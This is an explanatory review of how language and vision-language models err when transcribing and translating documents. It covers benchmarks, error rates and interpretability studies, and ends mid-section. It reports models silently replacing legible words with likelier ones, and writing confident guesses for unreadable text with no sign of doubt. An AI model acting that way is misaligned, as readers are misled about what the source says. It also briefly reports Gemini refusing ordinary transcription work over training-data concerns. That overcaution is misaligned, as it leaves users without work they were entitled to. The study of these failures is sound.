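# Reliability of Language Models in Transcription and Translation: Plausible Errors, False Corrections and How to Detect Them

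## Transcription, translation and how language models do them

Transcription turns the writing in an image, or the speech in a recording, into searchable text. Translation converts a text from one language into another. For decades people did both by hand or with software built for the task. Since 2023 they have also used general-purpose language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which accept images as well as text. These models are fast and cheap, and most of what they write is right when the source is a clear English document. But some of their errors fit the sentence so well that a reader will find them only by checking the original page, image or recording.

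An editor of the correspondence of US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore tried transcribing several of the letters with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, and found it very good. But American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) reports that in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills from Congress, the model wrote "Votes" where the page has "Vetos", which drastically changed the meaning. "Votes" is a common English word that fits a sentence about Congress, and no spellchecker would flag it.

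### Kinds of error

The Taylor-Fillmore error is a *plausible substitution*: a wrong word that fits the sentence and so does not look wrong.

*Normalisation* changes spelling, grammar or punctuation towards a standard form. Mark Humphries (2026), in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, compared three models on eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English records and found that all three changed a writer's "Mooss" to "Moose". This keeps the meaning and is welcome for many purposes, but the transcription no longer matches what the writer wrote.

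*Omission* means leaving out something the source contains. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of work with a model on the nineteenth-century registers of Havana's royal prison. The model's errors were typically omissions, such as a note in the margin, a second offence, or the short line recording a prisoner's death. Checking each transcribed word against the page will catch an invented word but miss an omission, because the missing words are not in the transcription.

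*Addition* means inserting text that isn't in the source. An extreme case comes from *ATHAAR* (2026), a dataset of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts. A scribe had stretched a letter along the line for decoration, and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller, faster relative of Gemini 3 Pro, produced 4,037 characters for an 11-character line. An added phrase in good period prose is harder to notice than an error of that size. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for any fluent output that nothing in the source supports, whether it replaces the source's words or is added to them.

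A *false correction* is a change that the model presents as fixing an error, although the source does not support it. Suppose a second model reviewed an accurate transcription of the presidential letter, changed "Vetos" to "Votes" and reported that it had fixed a misreading. The wrong word would be the same as if the first model had misread the letter, but readers would also be told that someone had checked it.

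### Faithful and normalised transcription

Whether "Moose" for "Mooss" counts as an error depends on what the transcription is for. A faithful, or diplomatic, transcription keeps the source's wording, spelling and mistakes. A normalised transcription changes some of these to make the text easier to read. Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Archives*, point out that historians share no standard. Some editors only tidy the layout, while others modernise capitals and spelling, write out abbreviations, or supply missing letters and words. They cite a 1997 work on editing by Stevens and Burg, who call all transcription a "form of translation".

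An edition differs from a careless copy in that the editor chooses the changes and declares them. The Taylor-Fillmore project aims to print every letter and punctuation mark as the author wrote it, and explains any exceptions at the front of the volume. Where an author wrote one word on top of another, the editors transcribe both, because the covered word is evidence that the author had a change of mind. When a model normalises text without notice, the user can't see the original form or tell that it was changed. Telling the model to copy exactly helps only partly. In the editor's trials, Gemini 3 Pro got nearly all the words right, but it struggled with nineteenth-century capitals and punctuation, only occasionally caught superscripts, and omitted all underlining.

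The mistakes in a source can matter as much as the rest of it, and correcting them can remove evidence. The misspelling "Mooss" shows a linguist how the writer spoke or learned to spell. A historian comparing several copies of a lost original can work out which scribe copied from which from the errors they share. A court needs the clause as the parties signed it, including any misspelt name, because the judge has to decide whether the mistake has any legal effect.

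### From image to text

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) identifies characters from their shapes. The earliest systems compared each printed character with stored templates and chose the closest match. This worked on clean scans but failed on unfamiliar typefaces and layouts. Programs that learned from examples did better, and by the mid-2000s ABBYY FineReader and Tesseract had made OCR of ordinary print reliable.

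Handwriting is harder because letters join, spacing varies and people write differently. Handwritten text recognition (HTR) software usually finds the lines on a page, cuts them out and reads them one by one. *Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (Chincholikar, Gopalan and Hasabnis, 2026) describes such a pipeline. One neural network marks where the characters are on the page, and another links those that belong to the same line. The software then crops each line into a strip, straightening it if the scribe wrote in a curve. A recogniser extracts visual features from the strip, passes information along it in both directions and, for each narrow slice of the strip, gives every possible character a probability. A last step, connectionist temporal classification, merges repeats and drops blanks, so that slices read as v, v, e,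 blank, t become "vet".

Such a recogniser learns something about which letters tend to follow which, but it does not use the characters it has already produced to predict the next one, and it has not been trained on a large body of general prose. Its mistakes are therefore often easy to spot. Humphries and colleagues give "furr5" and "5everal" as the type of error to expect from PyLaia, an older recogniser in Transkribus, the HTR service that historians use most.

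A vision-language model (VLM) does without the separate line-cutting stage. The user sends an image of the whole page with a written instruction. The model divides the image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and processes these together with the instruction. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being about three quarters of a word. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability

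p(y_t | y_before, image)

where y_t is the next token, y_before is everything the model has written so far, and the vertical bar means "given". Humphries and colleagues set the models' randomness control, called temperature, to zero, so that the model takes the most probable token each time. The model adds that token to y_before and computes again until the page is done.

The model's choice of word depends on both terms to the right of the bar, the image and the text so far. The image raises the probability of words whose shape matches the ink, and the text so far raises that of words that usually come next in such a sentence. The model has this second expectation, called the *language prior*, because it first learned language by predicting the next token across a vast amount of text. On a clear page, the image and the prior normally agree. When the ink is doubtful or the writer's form is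 rare, the prior can determine the output, and it sometimes outweighs ink that a person reads without difficulty. Humphries and colleagues suggest that a model may write "furs" for a fur trader's "furrs" because its training made "furs" the more likely output. A wrong token also becomes part of y_before, so the model predicts every later word partly from its own mistake.

Translation works the same way, with a text in place of the image, and so does speech transcription, with a recording. In each case, both the source and the likely wording influence the output. When they conflict, the output reads smoothly whichever prevails.

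These kinds of tools overlap. Transkribus's newer Titan recogniser uses the same transformer design as language models, and AI companies have built small VLMs solely for OCR, at first to get more training text, much of which was in PDFs that older software read badly. Chloë Farr writes in *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (Active History, 2026) that one of these small models was usually clearly the best until March 2026, but that they now differ in kind. Hunyuan OCR, for example, returns the position of each word on the page, so a reader can go straight from the transcription to the original writing.

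### Measuring errors

Researchers score a transcription by counting the edits needed to turn it into the correct text. The character error rate is

CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted characters, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same sum over words. WER normally comes out three or four times higher, since one bad letter spoils a whole word.

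The invented sentence "I regret the Vetos" has four words and 18 characters, including spaces. If the output is "I regret the Votes", two characters are wrong, so CER is 2/18, or 11.1 per cent, and WER is 1/4, or 25 per cent. If the output is "I regret the vetoes", one character differs and one is extra, so both rates are the same as before, although only "Votes" would mislead a reader. Additions can also push the rate past 100 per cent. The runaway Arabic line in *ATHAAR* by itself raised Gemini 3 Flash's CER on one group of manuscripts from 18.9 to 74.3 per cent, so an average over a small test can reflect one accident more than the model's usual work.

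Error rates also depend on which differences are counted. Humphries and colleagues report a strict count, which treats every difference as an error, and a modified count, which ignores differences in capitalization and punctuation as well as corrections of historical spelling, such as "employed" for "employ'd". The modified count suits someone who wants to search an archive, but a transcription meant to be faithful to the original should be judged by the strict count.

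### How accurate the models are

*Unlocking the Archives* was an early systematic test of general-purpose models on historical handwriting. Its authors assembled fifty English pages from 1761 to 1827, in 33 hands, mostly about the North American fur trade and many of them badly photographed. They kept to pages that, as far as they knew, had never been online. When they had tried well-known digital collections, Gemini often refused to answer on the grounds that it would be reciting its training data, and error rates on those collections came out misleadingly low. Each system transcribed the fifty pages ten times without any training on the handwriting. The average results, in per cent, were:

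| System (2024) | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.3 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.5 | 18.8 | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Transkribus Titan | 8.0 | 19.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Transkribus PyLaia | 10.3 | 27.0 | 7.6 | 17.4 |

Only Claude beat Titan on every measure, but it still got about one word in six wrong under strict scoring. Ignoring normalisation differences nearly halved its word errors.

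Those figures are now out of date. Humphries reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached a strict CER of 1.67 per cent and WER of 4.42 per cent on a similar English corpus of about 10,000 words. Without capitals and punctuation, the rates were 0.69 and 1.33 per cent. Humphries calls this human-level accuracy and puts it at four to five errors a page, not counting capitals and punctuation. The more detailed tally in the same post, 139 such errors in 10,060 words, works out at about three a page. At either rate, a hundred-page file would contain several hundred wrong words.

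Whether that is human-level depends on the standard used. Professional transcription services guarantee 99 per cent accuracy on legible documents. The 2024 paper took this to mean one wrong word in a hundred, while the 2026 post takes it to mean one wrong character in a hundred, which is a much looser standard. Gemini 3 Pro meets the character standard only if errors in capitals and punctuation are ignored. It misses the word standard either way, though narrowly when those errors are ignored. Neither test had people transcribe the same pages for comparison, and there is little evidence on ordinary human accuracy. Humphries and colleagues found error rates of around 10 per cent for people copying medical records, and only one study of historical documents, in which people got 35 to 43 per cent of words wrong in Italian manuscripts in an uncommon script. The model may well be more accurate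 than a student assistant in an archive, but it is probably less accurate than a documentary edition, which at least two people proofread several times.

Specialised software has also improved. According to Humphries's earlier post, *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, Transkribus gets about 20 per cent of English words wrong without training on the collection, and 6 to 8 per cent after a user has supplied dozens of sample pages. In June 2026 Transkribus released a successor to Titan. *Introducing Text Titan II* (Prokop 2026) gives the company's own figure for the average cut in CER, around 47 per cent. A cut of that size to Titan's result in the table would give a CER of a little over 4 per cent, still well above Gemini 3 Pro's.

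The broadest figures for models from the second half of 2026 come from the University of Basel's RISE Humanities Data Benchmark, which gives scores out of 100 rather than error rates. In early October 2026 the leading models scored 98 to 99 on advertisements in Fraktur, the German blackletter type of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. On fifteenth-century German manuscripts, where the model must also separate marginal notes from the main text, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 88.4, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 87.1. The newer Fable 5.1 scored lower, at 84.1. The most capable models can now also go back over a transcription and correct it. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, had OpenAI's November model go through 8,002 rows transcribed from a merchant's daybook, using the ledger's arithmetic to find and fix misread figures. Humphries judged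 the work more thorough than that of GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5, but gives no error rate.

The evidence is much less settled for languages other than English. According to a summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2025), Giorgia Crosilla, Lukas Klic and Giovanni Colavizza tested models of the Claude 3.5 generation on several languages and found that they performed better in English and had no consistent advantage over Transkribus. Later models have not closed the gap. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) reports that results depend strongly on the language and that even the best model is far from exact transcription.

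*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and unaided people on 500 difficult handwritten documents, two thirds of them in simplified Chinese. The people scored 77.09 overall, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.85. Gemini did better than the people on running text, perhaps partly because it followed the required format more closely, but it fell furthest behind them on tables. Between 63 and 91 per cent of the models' wrong text was either added with no counterpart on the page or more probable, as estimated by a separate language model, than the text on the page, compared with 49 per cent for people.

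Sanskrit shows how far results can fall. Chincholikar and colleagues tested three manuscripts, one with moderately complex pages, one crowded with commentary and one with text in circles:

| System | Moderate layout, CER | Dense layout, CER | Circular layout, CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35% | 44% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74% | 79% | 79% |
| HTR pipeline, no training on the manuscript | 32% | 34% | 52% |
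| HTR pipeline, trained on three pages | 20% | 26% | 48% |

Part of this is due to layout rather than language, because the measure also penalises lines that come out in the wrong order. When a person corrected the line-finding by hand, which took between 38 seconds and three minutes a page, the trained pipeline's error rates fell further, to 18, 20 and 36 per cent. The whole system, including training, ran on a laptop.

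## How a model overrides a word it can see

Faded ink and crowded pages cause many misreadings, but a model can also get a perfectly clear word wrong. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give the example of the misprint "prbolem", which a VLM will often transcribe as "problem". A person can see the swapped letters, and traditional OCR software copies them. The VLM writes a likelier word instead. (Blurred or missing text is a separate problem, because there the image really does leave something to guess.)

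### Visual evidence and the language prior

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectation, shows how the image and the language prior combine when a VLM chooses between two words, A and B:

p(A | text, image) / p(B | text, image) = [p(image | A, text) / p(image | B, text)] × [p(A | text) / p(B | text)]

Here "text" is what the model has written so far. The first bracket is the visual evidence and the second is the language prior.

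To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a letter mentions a man surnamed Mae. The last character looks more like an e than a c, so the image favours "Mae" over "Mac" by 4 to 1. But "Mac" is far more common, so the prior favours it by 20 to 1. Dividing 20 by 4 leaves "Mac" ahead by 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent. A model set to take the most probable token will write "Mac" every time, and the transcription won't show that the image favoured "Mae".

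If Macs did outnumber Maes by 20 to 1 in these letters, and the shape of the word favored "Mae" by only 4 to 1, guessing "Mac" would be right five times in six. A prior like this raises average accuracy but causes more errors on rare names and spellings. It does harm when the odds come from the wrong population, such as modern English prose when the letters come from a village where Mae is a common name, or when the model gets less information from the image than a person does. On a sharp print, a human reader might put the evidence for "Mae" at 100 to 1, which would favor "Mae" by 5 to 1 even with the same prior. So a model that overrides a legible word may have too strong a prior or too little visual information.

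The formula only describes the balance in a VLM's output. The model does not store these two numbers and multiply them. Experimenters can still test the description by changing one side of the balance at a time.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested DeepSeek-OCR with different numbers of visual tokens, the units in which an image reaches the language model. This small VLM can compress a page into as few as 64 of them. When the team replaced some words with absurd ones of similar shape, precision fell by 11.2 points in the setting with the fewest visual tokens, by 3.7 in a middle setting and by only 0.6 in one with more tokens. The model's output followed the prior more when it had less information from the image. It turned "Squeaker" into "Square" and, in a related test, "ayreadl" into "already".

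They also rendered pages of random letters, where the prior is no help. The precision of Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a large general-purpose VLM from Alibaba, fell from 98.7 to 56.8 per cent, while that of PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, fell only from 94.4 to 89.5. Not all of that loss comes from overriding. DeepSeek-OCR, for example, turned the random string "EYuoV" into "E'vuol", which is not a word either. The random pages show how much the prior normally contributes to a good score, but not how often it overrides a legible word.

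### The FaithC4 benchmark

Lee and colleagues, who work at Amazon, built a benchmark called FaithC4 to measure this, and published it in July 2026. They took 1,455 one-page texts from a large crawl of the web, 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered about 5 per cent of the characters and rendered the pages in clean nine-point type. The altered text is the correct answer, so any repair counts as an error. There were three kinds of alteration:

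- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word but keeps the first and last, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Chinese has no spaces between words, so the Chinese pages have no scrambled version.
- Visual substitution swaps letters for similar-looking ones, giving "stsndord".
- Random substitution replaces every letter in the word, giving "xkpmewqi".

In English, this affected 4 to 8 per cent of the words, all at least four letters long. The general-purpose models were simply asked to extract all the text, with no warning about odd spellings. Eight of the 15 systems appear below, with their WER on unaltered English pages and its rise, in percentage points, on altered ones.

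| System | Type | Unaltered WER | Scrambled | Visual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose VLM | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
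| GPT-5.4-mini | General-purpose VLM | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General-purpose VLM | 0.30% | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General-purpose VLM | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

Scrambling raised WER by 0.1 to 0.7 points for the two traditional OCR programs, by 0.1 to 3.4 for the five OCR-specialised VLMs, and by 0.6 to 6.9 for seven of the eight general-purpose VLMs. Scores on clean text did not predict these increases. Qwen3-VL-4B and Tesseract performed equally well on unaltered pages, but scrambling raised Qwen3-VL-4B's WER by nearly 20 times as much.

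Gemini 3 Flash was the exception among the general-purpose models. It lost at most 0.23 points, about as little as traditional OCR, and none of its errors on scrambled words restored the original word. Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between the classes to the strength of each system's language prior, which they did not measure. Gemini 3 Flash presumably has at least as strong a prior as the small open models that did worse, so its advantage may come from better visual evidence. Its good result applies only to crisp modern type, since the same model produced the runaway Arabic line in *ATHAAR*.

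A system's class is a rough guide at best. MinerU2.5-Pro stayed within a point of its clean score, while olmOCR-2-7B lost more under scrambling than most of the general-purpose models. In Lee and colleagues' Chinese figures, the ordering of the three classes does not hold, although they write that it holds in all three languages: Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate did not rise at all, while Tesseract's rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. In Korean, Tesseract got 40 per cent of the words wrong before any alteration, so it is not a useful comparison. Gemini 3 Flash was roughly level with Tesseract in Chinese, but lost 1.3 to 2.1 points in Korean.

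The commercial models in the test were GPT-5.4-mini and two of Google's Flash models. These are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and all three had successors by December 2026.

### How often a model restores the normal word

Lee and colleagues also sorted the errors on scrambled words by type. They call a word "rewritten" if the model output the original word instead of the scrambled one. The rewritten share was 24 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, 27 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B and 59 per cent for olmOCR-2-7B. They describe these as shares of all the altered words, which would mean that Qwen3.5-4B silently corrected more than one in four.

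They appear to be shares of the errors only, because the four types of error add up to 100 per cent for each system, with no share left for words copied correctly. Qwen3.5-4B also got only 3.0 per cent of scrambled words wrong in the paper's separate count of error rates. Twenty-seven per cent of that is about 0.8 per cent, so the model restored fewer than one scrambled word in a hundred. The same calculation gives 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.2 for Qwen3-VL-4B, 2.8 for olmOCR-2-7B and 4.8 for InternVL3.5-4B.

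An earlier workshop paper by Lee, Mohta and colleagues, also called *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, supports this interpretation, because it states that its equivalent percentages cover only the words a model failed to copy. It tested seven models on 1,706 scientific papers and software documents, and altered more of the text, about 12 per cent of the words in the scientific papers. There, visual substitution lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's F1 score by 14 points. F1 combines how much of the output is correct with how much of the page it captures.

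A rate of about 1 per cent is much less alarming than 27 per cent. At that rate, Qwen3-VL-4B restores about one word every two pages on FaithC4 pages with some 44 scrambled words each. But a real misspelling such as "Mooss" is usually closer to the normal word than a scramble is, so the rate on historical spelling could well be higher.

### Errors in unaltered words

Altering a few words also raised the error rate on the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40 per cent of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.93 per cent of the *unaltered* words wrong on pages with scrambled words. That ratio of 7.3 is the highest among the general-purpose models. The same calculation gives about 9 for olmOCR-2-7B. The ratio stayed between 1.2 and 2.7 for Tesseract and docTR, and was 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash under scrambling.

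The average English page had about 44 scrambled words and 555 intact ones. At Qwen3-VL-4B's error rates, that means roughly 2 errors among the scrambled words and 16 among the intact ones. Most of the errors were therefore not restored misspellings, and a person who checked only the odd-looking words would miss about 16 of the 18.

Lee and colleagues suggest that errors on altered words and errors elsewhere have a common mechanism, since models that rewrite more altered words also make more errors on the rest of the text. The mechanism may involve the strange strings in the preceding text. But they classified only the errors on altered words, so the other errors remain unexplained.

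The researchers checked the benchmark against 150 real product-compliance documents, from which each system had to extract Amazon's ten-character product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD. No code is much likelier than another, so a model has no familiar word to "correct" it to. Models that worked directly from the page image had a median F1 of 68.6 per cent. When an OCR system transcribed the page first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked out the codes, the median was 93.5 per cent. This comparison favours the two-step method, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much more capable than the small models that had to do both jobs alone, though one of those, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 93.8 per cent. Systems that did badly on random letters in FaithC4 tended to do badly here too, so the benchmark does predict, to some extent, how systems will perform on real documents with account numbers or shelf marks.

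### Inside one model

Lee and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-4B's internal representations to find out where rewriting starts. The model has 36 layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. The researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages, asked the model which word it was, and compared the model's representations for the normal and altered versions of that word.

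They recorded two quantities at every fourth layer and at the last layer. The first was the similarity between the two representations just before the model answers, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The second was attention to the highlighted patch of the image, which is the weight a layer gives to that part of the input.

The representations were almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. At the last layer, their similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for words with lookalike letters and 0.32 for random letters. Attention to scrambled words was 2.1 times its normal level at layer 4 and 1.9 times at layer 32, with a dip in between. Yet the model answered with the normal word for 4.9 per cent of scrambled words and 6.0 per cent of those with lookalike letters. It never did so for random letters, which don't resemble any word.

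The model was more likely to restore a scrambled word if the word's final representation had stayed close to that of the normal word. Of the 20 words it restored, 19 were in the closest quarter and none were in the furthest half. The paper gives the rewriting rate in the closest quarter as 4.66 per cent, but that quarter held about 100 words, so the rate should be about 19 per cent. Attention to the scrambled word was, if anything, slightly lower in the closest quarter.

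Lee and colleagues conclude that the shift in the representation controls whether the model rewrites the word. But their evidence is a correlation, and the last layer is a poor place to look for a cause because its state largely determines the answer. A model that is about to answer "standard" will be in much the same state whether the page has "standard" or "sdanartd". High similarity may just mean that the model has already restored the word and is about to write it.

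The probe does show that more attention to the right part of the page does not guarantee a faithful copy, but it rests on 20 cases in one small model and on an artificial task. The model reproduced only 69 per cent of scrambled words exactly when asked about them one at a time, compared with about 96 per cent when it transcribed whole pages. Some of the remaining answers were prominent words from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" for "Leonardo". Lee and colleagues attribute these to the alteration, but similar errors made up 2.8 per cent of answers when the word was intact, compared with about 4 per cent when it was altered.

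To show that an internal state causes an output, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, did this for text reading in the same model. They compared the model's representations of photographs with those of copies without the lettering, and identified the components that differed. Deleting those components at layer 18 lowered reading accuracy by 69.6 points, so the model depends on them to read. Lee and colleagues did not run an equivalent test for rewriting, which would push the representation of a scrambled word away from that of the normal word and see whether the model then spelled the word as printed.

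Other evidence suggests that attention matters more than Lee and colleagues' probe indicates. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied models that answered "PULL" for a sign edited to read "PULLa". Layers with more attention on the lettering gave the wrong word a lower probability. Mixing part of the state of the layer with the most attention on the lettering into the last layer raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on meaningless or incomplete sign text from 48.3 to 53.8. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues compared layers, while Lee and colleagues compared words. But people score 96.8 on the same test, so misplaced attention can explain only part of the problem.

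Specialised sign-reading software makes the same kind of error. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) reports that when the software misread a rare string, it typically produced the nearest familiar English word. The paper traces this bias toward familiar words to the decoder, the part that writes the characters one after another.

### Word length, model size and instructions

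In the probe, Qwen3-VL-4B restored short scrambled words most often: 18 of 208 with four to six letters, 2 of 63 with seven, and none of 138 that were longer. These 20 cases are too few to distinguish the clean cut-off that Lee and colleagues describe from a steady decline, and finding none in 138 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent.

Their explanation is that scrambling a long word moves more letters and so leaves less of it to recognise. If so, length does not protect a word with a single wrong letter from being corrected, because it still looks much like the original. The benchmark did not alter words of three letters or fewer, so it provides no direct evidence on a name like Mae. The results are less regular for real misspellings. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes" in Uruguayan documents.

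Larger models read clean pages better, but they are not reliably more faithful. In the Qwen3.5 family, WER on unaltered pages fell from 0.39 per cent with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.14 per cent with 9 billion. On altered pages, WER rose by an average of 1.6 points for the smallest model, 0.8 for the 2-billion model, and 1.2 to 1.3 for the three larger ones, up to 27 billion. In Qwen3-VL, the rise was also smallest with 2 billion parameters, at 0.9 points. It was largest with 4 billion, at 1.9, and levelled off at 1.4 in larger models.

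The workshop paper compared versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. On the scientific papers, random letters lowered F1 by 1.9 points for the large model and 9.9 for the small one. Visual substitution lowered it by 12.4 points for the large model and 14.2 for the small one. The large model's advantage therefore shrank from 8 points to 1.8 when the altered text was close to a real word.

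A user's obvious remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. Lee and colleagues tried this with two models, adding a warning that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters. It reduced the rise in WER by 30 to 50 per cent:

| Model and prompt | Unaltered WER | Scrambled | Visual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, plain | 0.29% | +2.04 | +2.05 | +1.69 |
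| Qwen3-VL-4B, "do not correct" | 0.66% | +1.07 | +1.33 | +1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, plain | 0.25% | +1.48 | +1.63 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, "do not correct" | 0.34% | +1.04 | +1.10 | +0.50 |

The benefit is smaller than that range suggests, because the instruction also caused errors on clean pages. With the columns added together, Qwen3-VL-4B's total WER fell by about a quarter on scrambled pages, from 2.33 to 1.73 per cent, but by only a tenth on pages with random letters. Under the plain prompt, scrambling also raised the model's WER by much less than the 3.31 points it lost in the main test. The paper does not explain this gap, which is larger than the effect of the instruction. Switching on step-by-step reasoning made little further difference, since neither model produced any reasoning about the page.

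The instruction is still worth including when a user wants a faithful transcription, but most of the errors remain. Changing the training is a more thorough remedy. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a follow-up to FaithC4, trains OCR models to transcribe what is on the page even when their prior favours something else.

### Ancient Greek and Arabic

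FaithC4 uses modern web text, and its languages are ones on which developers train heavily. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, ran a harsher version of the test on Ancient Greek and Arabic, with five open VLMs and two traditional recognisers. They rendered passages in period-appropriate type, first as written and then with the text disrupted. In the strongest character test, they shuffled all the letters of each sentence across its words and kept only the word lengths. The median rise in CER, in percentage points, was:

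| System | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken (traditional) | +2.79 | +2.53 |
| Tesseract (traditional) | +6.05 | +5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | +12.61 | +14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | +12.62 | +23.56 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +17.09 | +11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +16.85 | +10.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +42.45 | +26.24 |

In both languages, the least affected VLM lost far more than the most affected traditional recogniser. Shuffling whole words without changing their letters had little effect, at most 0.62 points in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. This suggests the models depend more on familiar spelling than on word order. The result does not rule out context as a cause of errors like "Votes" for "Vetos", because moving a word within the sentence doesn't supply a likelier word of the same shape.

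A page of shuffled letters has no original words for a model to restore, so a high error rate here need not mean repair. As Karamolegkou and colleagues point out, the VLMs may simply be worse at copying unfamiliar sequences. To separate the two possibilities, they went back to scans of real books and measured how much each token in a model's output owed to the image:

image gain = log p(token | text so far, image) − log p(token | text so far)

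In the invented example, if "Mac" and "Mae" are the only candidates, the image lowers the probability of "Mac" from 95 to 83 per cent. The model still writes "Mac", even though its gain is slightly negative. If a wrong word has a gain near zero, the model would probably have written it without the image, whereas a high gain means that the image made the wrong word more likely, as in an ordinary misreading.

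The measurement was possible for three of the VLMs, and their results differed in Greek. When olmOCR-2-7B wrote a different word from the one on the page, the median gain was 0.17, compared with 1.40 when it got only an accent or similar mark wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B had a higher median gain for wrong words (1.97) than for wrong marks (1.30), and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no significant difference. If the logarithms are natural, the image made olmOCR-2-7B's typical wrong word 1.2 times as likely and Qwen3-VL-8B's about 7 times as likely. In Arabic, the median gain was lower for wrong words than for wrong marks in all three models.

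So two models can write equally fluent wrong words for different reasons, and a plausible substitution does not necessarily mean that the prior overrode the image. A high gain does not rule out the prior either, because the researchers measured the gain only for the token that the model wrote. The image may have given the correct token an even larger gain, as it does for "Mae".

If the cause varies, a single remedy is unlikely to work everywhere, and Karamolegkou and colleagues found that none did. They tried two methods that give the image extra weight while the model writes. One, called M3ID, compares the model's scores with and without the image and exaggerates the difference:

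new score = (1 + w) × log p(token | text so far, image) − w × log p(token | text so far)

With w at 0.5, the highest value tested, the odds for "Mac" in the example drop from 5 to 1 to 2.5 to 1, so the model still writes "Mac". It would write "Mae" only if w were above about 1.16, and a weight that large would also amplify every real misreading. In the experiment, M3ID lowered the median CER of the two Qwen3-VL models in Greek by 1.06 and 1.73 points, but raised it in Arabic by 7.76 and 2.91. The other method, visual contrastive decoding, compares the clean image with a noisy copy. It lowered the median CER by 2.95 and 0.50 points in Arabic and had no significant effect in Greek. Correcting the finished text without the image also had opposite effects in the two languages.

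Blocking every token outside the expected script can increase errors, even though it can't turn one Greek word into another. In Arabic, it raised DeepSeek-OCR's median CER by 79 points but made little difference to the other four VLMs. In Greek, it made all five worse, by 12 to 75 points.

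## What a model writes when it cannot read or hear the source

When a stain or a tear hides a word, a careful human transcriber writes "[illegible]" or puts a doubtful reading in brackets, but a language model usually writes a word without marking it as doubtful. This fault differs from changing a legible "prbolem" to "problem", because here the page no longer shows which word is right.

Suppose that a stain covers the last letter of the surname Mae in the earlier example. The image now fits "Mae" and "Mac" equally well, so only the prior of 20 to 1 separates them, and the model gives "Mac" a probability of about 95 per cent. "Mac" may even be the best guess, but in the transcription it looks the same as a word the model could read, so the reader has no reason to check the stain. Giving the image more weight might help the model get a legible "Mae" right, but it makes no difference here because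 the image fits both names equally well.

### Hidden characters

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that tests whether models indicate when a character is unreadable. It has 400 test questions about documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices. For each question, software located the characters of the answer in the image, and the researchers blurred or covered some of them. According to the published version, they decided which damaged characters were still readable by cropping out each one and giving it to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with a person settling any disagreement. Cropping removed the rest of the word, so the two models couldn't work out the character from context.

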